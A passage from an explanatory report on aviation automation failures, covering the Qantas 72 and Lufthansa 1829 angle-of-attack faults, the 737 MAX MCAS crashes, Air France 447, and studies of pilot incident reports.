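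But the pilots had very little time to compare these things, because only about three seconds passed between the first false movement and the nose-down elevator. The aircraft was then in negative g for a few seconds, which lifts people and loose objects towards the ceiling. SHK thought this probably impaired the pilots' ability to respond rationally. Someone had also run the stabiliser trim nose-down from the captain's control wheel. At about 24,000 feet, the aircraft reached 400 knots, the highest speed it was designed for.

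The pilots talked throughout but could not agree on which way to turn. The co-pilot called for a right turn and then, about eight seconds later, repeatedly for a left turn. Both said that they needed to climb. SHK concluded that the pilots were probably disoriented and recommended standard first calls for unexpected events. The Flight Safety Foundation also noted the lack of immediate communication when the false pitch appeared. If the co-pilot had promptly said that his display showed level flight, the captain could have compared that with what he saw on his own.

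Both pilots had practised the procedure for disagreeing displays in a simulator, but the simulator kept showing the cautions in extreme attitudes, whereas the aircraft removed them. FlightGlobal reported that the operator's manuals also left out crucial aspects of how the displays behaved in an upset. If the pilots remembered their training, they might have taken the missing caution as a sign that the displays agreed, though this can't be tested from the voice recording.

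SHK attributed the accident to "insufficient operational prerequisites for the management of a failure in a redundant system". It asked aviation authorities in Europe, Canada and the United States to ensure that displays keep relevant cautions visible in extreme attitudes.

The investigators also had to sort true readings from false ones. The flight data recorder normally took its attitude data from the first inertial unit, so it had stored the false pitch and bank. The recorded heading and ground speed came from the same unit and did not match the aircraft's movement either. The investigators spent months reconstructing how the aircraft had flown from the other recorded values, calculations and simulations, which no pilot could have done in 80 seconds.

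### A fault that only half appeared

On Qantas flight 72, the pilots quickly identified which displays were unreliable, but the flight-control computers were still using false data. The Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air on 7 October 2008. It had three air data inertial reference units, each combining an air data computer and an inertial unit. At 12:40:26 local time, both parts of the first one began to produce errors.

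The errors in the air data were spikes, wrong values that lasted a moment before the correct ones returned. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) concluded that the box's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The angle of attack in normal cruise is 2° to 3°, but eight seconds after the fault began, the recorder captured a value of 50.6° from the first source.

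The box detected that its inertial data were wrong and marked them as invalid, so other systems could ignore them. But it marked most of the air data as valid, including most of the spikes. The inertial errors persisted, whereas the air data came from fresh measurements and looked normal between spikes. The box's self-tests covered almost every problem its makers had foreseen, but none could detect this fault.

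The autopilot disconnected after two seconds, and the captain took manual control. Brief stall and overspeed warnings began to sound. In the two minutes before the nose went down, the voice recorder captured at least 22 caution chimes, 10 stall warnings and 7 overspeed warnings, or about one alert every three seconds.

The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. The captain judged that the aircraft was not near a stall or overspeed and flew using the steady instruments. The crew also saw a message and a light indicating that the inertial half of the first unit had failed. Within about a minute and a half, they had identified the faulty unit and stopped relying on the captain's display.

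They had no such warning about the air data half. The aircraft did not display angle of attack to the pilots, and none of the messages before the first pitch-down indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain did not trust the aircraft's indications and asked for the first officer, who had just gone on a rest break. The second officer was relaying this request over the interphone when the nose dropped.

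#### The 1.2-second filter

The flight-control computers compared all three angle-of-attack sources. If the three agreed, the computers used the average of sources 1 and 2. If source 1 or 2 suddenly deviated from the others, the computers held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, which was usually long enough for a brief error to pass.

That worked for a single spike, but the computers returned to the live measurements when the 1.2 seconds ended. A second spike arriving at exactly that moment could enter the calculation without starting a new holding period. Averaging alone would not make it harmless, because the average of 50.6° and a normal 2° is about 26°, and an A330 normally flies between 1° and 10°.

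At 12:42:27, two minutes and one second after the first fault, the computers responded to such a spike by pushing the nose down. The angle-of-attack value suggested that the wing was close to a stall, so envelope protection acted to prevent one. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the sudden movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The recorder measured a vertical acceleration of −0.80 g, and the force was probably stronger at the back of the cabin.

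The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it lost about 150 feet. It then responded normally and the captain began the recovery. In all, the aircraft descended 690 feet over 23 seconds before returning to its cruising altitude. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened.

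#### Following the messages

The crew then worked through the messages on the central alert display. About 80 seconds after the pitch-down, they followed the displayed instruction for the inertial fault and switched the captain's attitude and heading to the third box. The switch replaced the inertial data on the captain's display, but the first box's air data continued to reach both that display and the flight-control computers.

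The crew received another fault message, this time for the third flight-control computer, and switched that computer off and on again. About 40 seconds later, the nose dropped again, less severely, and the aircraft descended 400 feet. The captain's sidestick again had no effect for at least two seconds.

The flight controls then changed from normal law, the set of rules with full envelope protection, to alternate law, which omits high angle-of-attack protection. The crew received a message that protections had been lost. Automatic trim had also stopped, so they thought the controls had gone one stage further, to direct law, in which the control surfaces simply follow the sidestick. They still feared another pitch-down and decided to land at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport.

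By now, new messages were constantly pushing older ones down the screen. Some reappeared as soon as the crew cleared them, and the pilots could not silence the warnings. They decided the alert display was no longer helping. Qantas 32, an A380 flight two years later, produced an even longer stream of messages.

The pilots called the airline's maintenance staff in Sydney, who could see the fault messages on the ground. About half an hour after the fault began, the staff noticed that the messages had the first box in common, but conflicting information about the elevators made them hesitate. They later suggested switching off the third flight-control computer. The crew tried this, but the alerts continued. The aircraft landed just under 52 minutes after the first fault.

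The pilots could tell from what they saw that the first box was faulty and that other instruments were reliable. They had no good way to know that the box's air data half could make the aircraft dive, or that they should switch that half off. A message with this instruction appeared only at 13:13, 28 minutes after the second pitch-down, and the investigators could not establish how long it stayed on the screen. The ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate.

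Airbus needed three versions of its procedure to isolate the faulty box reliably, even with the box identified in advance. On 15 October, eight days after the accident, it issued a bulletin that told crews who saw an inertial fault to switch off both halves of the affected box, air data first. According to the ATSB (2011), Airbus amended this in December to cover a box whose "off" lights failed to come on. It revised the procedure again in January 2009, after a similar fault on another Qantas A330, to make sure other systems could not use the false data.

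Airbus also removed the 1.2-second holding period from the software. The new version checks each angle-of-attack source for inconsistent or oscillating values. If it finds any, it rejects that source's air data for the rest of the flight and suppresses the false stall warnings the source would otherwise cause.

#### What the recorders could establish

The investigators compared two recorders to work out which data the box had marked as invalid. The flight data recorder switched to another box whenever the first one marked a value as invalid, but the airline's routine monitoring recorder mostly did not. Spikes in the inertial data appeared only on the monitoring recorder, so the box must have marked them as invalid. Spikes in the air data appeared on both recorders, so the box must have marked them as valid.

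The recorders sampled most values once a second, but the box sent out some of them 8 or 16 times a second, so the recorders missed many spikes. The investigators never found what triggered the fault. They thought software errors, vibration and radio interference were unlikely triggers, and they had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

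The ATSB knew of only three cases of this fault in more than 128 million hours of operation. One occurred in 2006 on the same aircraft, with the same unit and similar alerts, but without a pitch-down. Investigators found it in the aircraft's technical log while examining the 2008 accident. Faults that end without injury can easily stay in such logs, which is one reason accident reports are a poor guide to how often crews handle such faults successfully.

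### Two frozen sensors against one working sensor

On Qantas 72, comparing three sources failed to screen out the one that was faulty. The comparison also failed on Lufthansa flight 1829, where two of the three sources were faulty. The Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. During the climb, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes stuck at nearly the same angle, so the flight-control computers rejected the third, which was working.

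The stuck vanes caused no trouble at first, because their angle was normal for that part of the climb. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) increases, so the computers lower the angle at which envelope protection intervenes. Near 31,000 feet, this limit fell below the vanes' stuck angle, and the protection pushed the nose down.

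With working vanes, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, and the protection stops. The stuck vanes' reading did not change, so the nose-down command continued. The dive could also raise the Mach number, which would lower the limit further and strengthen the command. In an emergency directive that December, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned that, in the worst case, even pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop the descent.

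The aircraft descended to about 27,000 feet before the captain levelled it by holding the sidestick back. He had to keep holding it there because the protection was still commanding the nose down. The pilots' one useful clue was an abnormal rise in the strip on the airspeed scale that marks the speed at which the protection will act. The aircraft did not display angle of attack, but the strip is calculated from it and so gave them an indirect indication of its value.

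Holding the sidestick back gave the crew time to exchange messages with the airline's technicians. They then switched off air data to the flight-control computers. Without enough sources to compare, the computers changed to alternate law, which disabled the high angle-of-attack protection, so the captain no longer had to pull back on the sidestick. The flight continued to Munich, and no one was hurt.

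The crew only had to recognise that the protection was acting on false data and know how to disable it. They did not need to identify which vanes had stuck. EASA's directive gave other crews a procedure for doing this, which was to keep one air data source on and switch off the other two. The procedure works even if the remaining source has a stuck vane, because the protection no longer acts on that source's data.

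The Lufthansa crew had far more time than the crew of West Air Sweden 294, and the captain could counter the automation by hand. The crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 also faced automation that lowered the nose because of false angle-of-attack data, but at a much lower altitude. The Lufthansa crew's recovery does not show that most crews would find the same solution.

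### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

False values can also arise inside a flight-control computer rather than in the sensors. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down and lost height. The crew diverted to Tampa, where ambulances took at least 15 people to hospital. According to an emergency directive that EASA issued the following month, the autopilot stayed engaged throughout and the loss of height was brief.

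On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. The directive concerned the elevator aileron computer, which turns commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. Airlines had to correct the affected computers before carrying passengers again. Most aircraft needed an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to install, but some needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction.

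Airbus and EASA responded quickly, which shows how seriously they took the risk but does not establish what happened on the JetBlue flight. Airbus wrote only that radiation "may" corrupt the data, and EASA called a computer malfunction a possible contributing factor. A particle can change a stored value without damaging the chip, so a computer may work perfectly when engineers test it afterwards. The Qantas investigators had faced the same difficulty in 2008.

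## Comparisons of crews who met the same fault

Sometimes investigators can compare a crew who crashed with another crew who met the same fault and landed. In November 2018, weeks after a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, the retired US accident investigator Roger Cox asked why one crew had coped with a stall warning and a trim fault when the next crew, in the same aircraft, had not (Fortune, 2018). A third crew met a similar fault in Ethiopia the following March. Investigators can also compare the crew of Air France flight 447 with other Airbus crews who also lost their airspeed readings to pitot icing but landed.

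### How one false angle spread through the 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board and a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° higher than the right one. An engineer had installed the left sensor the day before to fix an earlier fault. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report, a repair workshop had most likely miscalibrated it. The old sensor had failed in a way the aircraft could detect, and warning flags had replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display, whereas the new one supplied false data.

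The 737 dates from the 1960s and keeps its two sides largely separate, with one set of sensors, computers and displays for the captain and another for the first officer. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, point out that this leaves the pilots to work out which side has failed. On Flight 610, the false angle affected the captain's side in several ways:

- The stick shaker on the captain's control column went off as the nose rose for take-off, and it continued for most of the flight.
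- The left air data computer, which uses angle of attack to correct its pressure readings, produced values that were too low. Seconds after take-off, the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173. Half a minute later, the altitudes were 340 and 570 feet. Messages reported both disagreements.
- On the captain's speed scale, the strips marking the lowest and highest safe speeds eventually met, which left no speed that looked safe.
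- Once the flaps were up, the aircraft began to trim itself nose-down.

The nose-down trim came from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing added because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, or tailplane, only in manual flight with the flaps up, when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. It took that measurement from one sensor at a time.

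Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° at low speed, over about ten seconds. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again. A false high reading stays high whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle could repeat indefinitely. KNKT calculated that two uncorrected activations would be enough to reach the stabiliser's nose-down limit.

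Pulling back on the column stopped nose-down trim from the autopilot but not from MCAS. Pulling operates a switch under the floor that stops the trim motor, but Boeing disabled that switch during MCAS activations because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling. Barshi and colleagues argue that this made the aircraft seem unpredictable to a pilot who could not tell which system was trimming, although a designer could have predicted its behaviour exactly.

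### Three crews and three outcomes

| | Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cockpit | Two pilots and an off-duty first officer | Two pilots | Two pilots |
| What they knew | The captain knew about the new sensor; the crew had no information about MCAS | The voice recorder captured no talk of earlier faults; the crew had no information about MCAS | Boeing and the FAA had published instructions after the Lion Air crash |
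| False angle (left compared with right) | About 21° higher | About 21° higher | About 59° higher, starting just after take-off |
| What they saw | Stick shaker, disagreeing speeds and altitudes, repeated nose-down trim | The same | The same, and a master caution light |
| What they tried | Gave control to the first officer, checked displays against the standby instruments, switched off electric trim | Trimmed nose-up more than 20 times, extended and retracted the flaps, looked for the airspeed checklist | Trimmed nose-up, switched off electric trim, later switched it on again |
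| Result | Landed after about 96 minutes | Crashed after about 11 minutes; all 189 died | Crashed after about 6 minutes; all 157 died |

The captain of Flight 043 gave control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with the standby instruments and found that his own was wrong. KNKT suggests that he may have handed over control before making this check because he knew about the earlier faults and the replaced sensor. That knowledge gave him reason to suspect one side more than the other.

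The trim problem continued after the captain found the good display. While he was looking down for the handbook, the off-duty pilot in the spare seat told him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain then noticed that the stabiliser moved nose-down a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. He judged this to be a runaway stabiliser, a fault whose procedure 737 pilots memorise, and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. By then MCAS had activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

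A few minutes later the captain switched the electric trim back on. The nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The off-duty pilot may have made a difference, since he was free to watch the aircraft while the other two were busy. In KNKT's account, he gave the warning and the captain chose the cutout switches, though some press reports in 2019 credited the off-duty pilot with the solution too.

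The captain had stopped the effect without finding its cause. In his safety report he wrote that the speed trim system, an older automatic function, was "running to the wrong direction", and that he suspected the difference in speeds was the cause. In the aircraft's log he listed the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the control-column feel system. He left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. An engineer in Jakarta worked from that entry, flushed the left air-pressure lines and released the aircraft.

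A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would probably have led the engineer to the faulty one. The MAX was supposed to have that message, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The two Lion Air flights are not independent trials, because the first crew's incomplete diagnosis contributed to the second crew meeting the same fault.

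About a minute after take-off on Flight 610, the captain called for the memorised actions for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not perform them, and more than three and a half minutes passed before he found the checklist and began to read it. He had also asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude. As on Aeroperú 603, the controller's answer came from the aircraft's own transponder, so it added no independent evidence.

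Barshi and colleagues think the checklist could have led the crew to the reliable speed display, but details from KNKT make that less certain. The checklist's comparison required steady, trimmed flight, which the aircraft never held for long. It also counted a speed as unreliable if it differed from a table value by more than 20 knots, and the two displays differed from each other by only about 15.

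After the first MCAS activation, the captain had the flaps extended again. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, so for almost two minutes the crew unknowingly prevented the problem. The crew then retracted the flaps, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of the change. Barshi and colleagues believe the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed extended.

For the next five minutes the captain countered each activation with the thumb switches and kept the aircraft under control. He then asked the first officer to take over, without ever having told him how much he was trimming. The next activation lasted eight seconds and moved the trim setting from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer responded with one second of nose-up trim, which recovered 0.1 units. Further activations took the setting down to 0.3. The first officer was pulling with up to 103 pounds of force,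 while certification rules limit the force a design may require for a short time to 75 pounds. The recorders stopped less than a minute after the eight-second activation.

KNKT connects this with training records that describe the first officer's difficulties in handling the aircraft, but notes that the captain handed over control without mentioning the need to trim. The aircraft felt normal at the handover, so the first officer had no reason to expect what came next.

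Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 tests whether the right instructions were all the Lion Air crew had lacked. In an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, the FAA had described the effects of a false angle of attack and told crews to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew used them after the second activation, far sooner than the crew of Flight 043. But the captain had not fully restored the trim first, so the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls.

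The crew tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and could not. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the air load on the stabiliser grows with speed. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim moved nose-up twice, briefly, so the switches were probably on again, contrary to the directive. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time. The crew had identified the right procedure, but it worked only if they restored the trim before cutting off the electric trim and kept the speed down afterwards.

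### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Before certifying an airliner, a manufacturer has to rate how serious each failure would be. The rating for an unintended MCAS activation depended on how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing followed FAA guidance and made four assumptions:

1. Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted control input and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, without a special procedure.
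2. Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column.
4. Pilots would follow the procedures they had memorised.

Boeing checked these assumptions with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the simulated stabiliser move at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate a false angle of attack because it wanted to test the response to MCAS regardless of what had triggered it. The test pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no disagreeing speeds or altitudes to deal with.

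The tests may also have understated the trim problem. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6° and raised the limit to 2.5° in 2016. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tested the larger movement in the simulator. One passage says that Boeing tried it at low speed and rated it minor, while another says that no simulator test reached 2.5°. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would trim each one out.

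On this basis Boeing rated the failure "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating did not require detailed analyses of how single faults spread, and it allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. KNKT thought a "hazardous" rating, one level higher, would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, because it requires a chance of failure below one in 10 million and usually means comparing two sensors.

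On the recorded flights, the Lion Air pilots began pulling on the column within about three seconds, roughly as Boeing had assumed, but their later responses were slower than it had assumed. The captain of Flight 610 did not trim until the first activation had run for its full ten seconds, and he took eight seconds to trim against the second. Even the crew who landed needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

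The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions, and concluded that the company had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. That conclusion is well supported because it does not depend on explaining why two crews crashed and one did not. Even the crew that landed safely did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

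### The dispute over pilots and design

Many people argued that the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure should have been enough. It was short, pilots were supposed to have memorised it, and it worked on Flight 043 for a crew who had never heard of MCAS. The captain of Flight 610 also kept the aircraft under control for several minutes with the thumb switches alone. If he had trimmed fully and then used the cutout switches, he would probably have prevented the crash.

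The MCAS malfunction did not look like the runaway stabiliser that pilots had trained for. A typical runaway is continuous, but MCAS trimmed for a few seconds, stopped when the pilot used the thumb switches, and started again after a pause. The speed trim system also moves the stabiliser in normal flight, so a turning trim wheel was not alarming in itself. KNKT said the noise of the stick shaker could have hidden the sound of the wheel. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the course for pilots moving to the MAX did not repeat the runaway procedure. Albright (2019), a pilot who analyses accidents on his own site, called it a bad assumption that pilots would treat an MCAS malfunction like any other trim problem.

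Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018 list 26 stick-shaker events on older 737s without MCAS. KNKT says angle-of-attack failures caused most events of this kind. The crew returned, diverted or continued to the destination in 25 of the 26 events, and the records do not show what the remaining crew decided. Ordinary 737 crews could evidently cope with a false stall warning, and often with the disagreeing instruments that came with it. MCAS made the same failure much more dangerous.

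Investigators still disagree about how much the pilots' actions mattered. When Ethiopia published its final report on Flight 302 in December 2022, US investigators accepted that MCAS was part of the cause but disputed that it had made the aircraft unrecoverable. They believed the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said in the agency's announcement of its 2019 report that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

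Both sides can be right about the facts. A crew could have saved each aircraft, and Boeing had relied on crews responding faster and more consistently than these three did. A designer has to plan for the range of pilots who will fly the aircraft, including tired ones and those with weak training records. That a crew could have recovered is therefore a poor defence of the design, though it is still a good reason to improve the training.

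### What regulators changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with new software that compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes high, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column. All MAX aircraft must have a message that tells pilots when the sensors disagree, and pilots practise the failure in a simulator. When EASA approved the aircraft in January 2021, it also allowed crews to stop a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker.

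These changes were specific to the MAX, but most of the NTSB's seven earlier recommendations were about certification in general. The NTSB wanted the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses. It also wanted cockpit systems that diagnose failures and direct the crew to the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once.

In December 2020, Congress addressed part of this by barring the FAA from certifying new airliner designs after the end of 2022 unless their alerting systems help pilots prioritise their actions. The two versions of the MAX still awaiting certification, the 7 and the 10, did not meet that requirement and missed the deadline. Congress exempted them in December 2022 in return for two additions across the MAX family: a calculated angle of attack that can serve as a third source alongside the two vanes, and a way for pilots to shut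 off false stall and overspeed warnings.

Airlines must fit both additions to existing aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. The MAX 10 was still uncertified at the end of 2025, so that deadline cannot fall before the end of 2028. In 2026, an airline can still legally fly a MAX with only two sources of angle of attack. If the two sources disagree, the software can disable MCAS, but the pilots must still work out which side is wrong.

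### Air France 447 and the other pitot-icing events

Airbus gives its flight-control software more power to limit a pilot's actions than Boeing traditionally has. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared the two companies' approaches and concluded that each has its own risks. When ice blocks the pitot tubes, the airspeed readings become unreliable, so much of the Airbus software's assistance shuts off and the pilots have to take over.

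Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, which does not prevent a stall. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were at the controls. The speed on the left display was wrong for 29 seconds and the standby speed for 54 seconds, according to the 2012 final report by the French investigators, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses pour la Sécurité de l'Aviation Civile (BEA).

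The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. The stall warning sounded briefly at the start, then began again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds. The co-pilot kept pulling back, the wing stalled, and the aircraft fell into the ocean. The whole sequence took less than four and a half minutes. The captain came back to the cockpit during the fall, but none of the three pilots said that the aircraft had stalled.

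#### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning depended on the angle-of-attack vanes, which were working. But a vane needs enough airflow to line up with it, so the computers rejected all angle-of-attack values when the measured speed was below 60 knots. Without a valid angle, the stall warning could not sound. The cutoff prevents false warnings on the ground, and an airliner in normal flight never goes that slowly.

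Flight 447's measured airspeed could drop below 60 knots even though the aircraft was moving much faster. It was falling with its nose up, and the air met it from so far below that the forward-facing pitot tubes no longer measured the air's full pressure. At impact, the aircraft was descending at about 10,900 feet per minute, or 108 knots, with a ground speed of 107 knots, for a combined speed of roughly 150 knots. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the stall warning stopped, although the wing was deeply stalled.

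When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots, the computers accepted the angle-of-attack values again, and the stall warning returned. When he pulled back, which was the wrong action, the warning could stop. Lowering the nose therefore seemed to cause the warning, and a pilot who already doubted his instruments could reasonably have taken this as evidence that the warning was false.

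That effect may have removed a later chance to recover, but it cannot explain why the pilots did not act on the warning earlier. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it first stopped in this way, and the co-pilot had continued to pull back. Neither pilot mentioned it, so the voice recorder does not show whether they disbelieved it, failed to register it or misunderstood what it required.

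The NTSB cites the BEA's conclusion that the failure messages, which appeared one after another on the central display, did not let the crew quickly diagnose blocked pitot tubes or connect the messages with the right procedure. The BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for this situation. The recommendation was closed by February 2019, with EASA's response rated "partially adequate".

#### How the other crews responded

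During the investigation, the BEA studied thirteen other cases in which A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed at cruising altitude. It chose cases for which it had both recorded data and the crew's account. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and all the aircraft landed safely.

Most of those crews did not make a textbook diagnosis. Four did not recognise that their airspeed readings were unreliable. The BEA found no sign in the data or the pilots' accounts that crews had carried out the memorised actions for unreliable airspeed. The stall warning went off in nine cases, mostly because of turbulence in alternate law rather than because a pilot had pulled back on the stick. The warning surprised many crews, who were inclined to think it was wrong.

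The other crews differed from the crew of Flight 447 in how they handled the aircraft. Their unintended altitude changes stayed within about 1,000 feet. Five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. The loss of valid speed readings was not always shorter than on Flight 447. In one case it lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds. An A330 in steady cruise will stay close to a safe speed if the pilots leave its pitch and thrust roughly as they were. These crews mostly did so until the ice cleared.

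The crews who landed had often failed to identify the fault, but they had not added a large error of their own, which supports Bainbridge's argument for stabilising a process before diagnosing it. The same approach would not have been enough on the 737 MAX, where holding the controls steady let the nose-down trim build up. A crew had to take specific action on the automation within minutes.

### What these comparisons can isolate

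Comparing crews rules out some explanations. The two Lion Air flights had the same aircraft and sensor, with the same 21° error, so a worse fault cannot explain why the second one crashed. The BEA's thirteen cases show that losing airspeed readings in cruise does not by itself make an A330 or A340 uncontrollable.

Many other things changed along with the crew. Flight 043 had a third pilot, a captain who knew about the new sensor, and a first officer who was flying with good instruments from early on. Its captain also declared an urgent problem to the controller. The crew of Flight 610 did not, and they received eight changes of heading while trying to control the aircraft. With only one success and one failure, each of these differences matches the difference in outcome, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. Flight 302 differed from both, with a larger false angle and a take-off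 from a much higher airport.

Thirteen safe landings are also a small sample. Even if one crew in five crashed after such a fault, the chance of thirteen crews in a row landing safely would be about 5.5% (0.8¹³). The BEA did not choose its cases at random, and a crew who met heavier turbulence or had less time to prepare for bad weather may have had a harder task even with the same fault.

Knowing the outcome affects how anyone reads these flights. In a 1975 study of hindsight bias, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than those he didn't tell, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. A reader who knows that Flight 447 stalled will notice the stall warning among the other sounds and messages, but the co-pilots heard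 it among indications they already had reason to doubt.

The outcome also affects which decisions people criticize. The captain of Flight 043 flew on to Jakarta for about an hour and a half with the stick shaker active, no autopilot and the electric trim switched off, a decision KNKT called "highly unusual". The flight usually appears as the example of a crew who got it right, but if the aircraft had crashed on the way, the decision to continue would probably be considered a main cause.

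Hindsight may have influenced what the crew of Flight 043 told investigators, who questioned them after the next crew had died, when everyone involved had reason to think about the trim. The captain's own safety report is a better guide to what he understood at the time, because he filed it early the next morning, probably before he knew of the crash. In it he briefly described the trim problem, between the altitude disagreement and the decision to continue, and attributed it to the wrong system.

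## Incident reports and pilot surveys

Most automation surprises never reach an accident investigator. The crew sorts the problem out and lands, and the only record is what the pilots choose to say in a safety report, like the one the captain of Lion Air 043 filed, or in a survey. These accounts are the main evidence on how common surprise is in ordinary flying and how often a real fault causes it.

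### Surprises in the 2012 safety reports

US pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. For *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched it for reports from 2012 in which airline crews mentioned the autopilot, autothrottle, flight management computer or related equipment. They found 558, and in 234 of them (42%) the autoflight system had done something that surprised the pilots. This percentage depends on the search terms and is not a rate per flight.

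The aircraft's behaviour surprised the crew in 170 of the 234 cases. In 149 of these, the aircraft had changed its speed, height or course substantially before the crew noticed. In another 35 cases, the autoflight system itself changed, such as when the autopilot disconnected or a component froze. A further 28 cases involved a display or data that vanished from the flight management computer. This fits Woods and Sarter's finding that crews tend to learn of a problem from the aircraft's movements.

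More than half of the surprises (55%) came during arrival and approach, and only 13% in cruise. Trippe and Mauro suggest that controllers change an aircraft's route and altitude most often near an airport, so pilots have to reprogram the automation while they are busy. The 11 component failures were spread more evenly over the flight, as one would expect if they depend mainly on how long the equipment has been running.

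Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise in 213 cases:

| Trigger | Share of 213 cases |
|---|---|
| Pilots' own actions | 66% |
| Autoflight system | 16% |
| Another aircraft system | 8% |
| Weather or other outside conditions | 7% |
| Other | 3% |

Equipment therefore triggered about a quarter of the surprises directly, and eight of the ten autopilot disconnections. In 73 of the 140 cases that pilots triggered, they were trying to follow a controller's instruction when they made the mistake, and in about 28 they were trying to cope with an equipment problem. Adding those 28 to the 51 or so that equipment triggered directly brings the share of cases involving an equipment problem to about 37%.

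None of these figures is a count of confirmed faults. Pilots often wrote that they had called the maintenance staff but rarely reported what the staff had found, so Trippe and Mauro could seldom verify a reported malfunction. A pilot's diagnosis is a weak substitute for those findings. The captain of Lion Air 043, for example, wrongly blamed the speed trim system.

The pilots noticed the problem first in 78% of cases. Air traffic controllers noticed it before them or at the same time in 20% of all cases, but in 69% of course deviations. Without radar, many of those crews might have flown on for some time without being surprised. If neither the crew nor a controller notices a deviation, no one reports it. US pilots have an extra reason to report a deviation that a controller has seen, because a prompt report can protect them from a penalty for an unintentional violation. They have no such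 reason to report a false reading that they recognised and ignored, so the database probably underrepresents cases in which a crew correctly worked out what to trust.

In 110 of the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after a surprise, the crew recovered with some automation still engaged. In the other 90, the crew took manual control. If the cause was a programming error, the equipment was working and it was reasonable to keep using it. The study does not show how the pilots decided that the equipment was working.

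### The working group's four sets of data

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, reviews 26 accidents, 20 major incidents that official bodies had investigated, and 734 safety reports from 2001 to 2007. It also uses summary data from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers sat in the cockpit.

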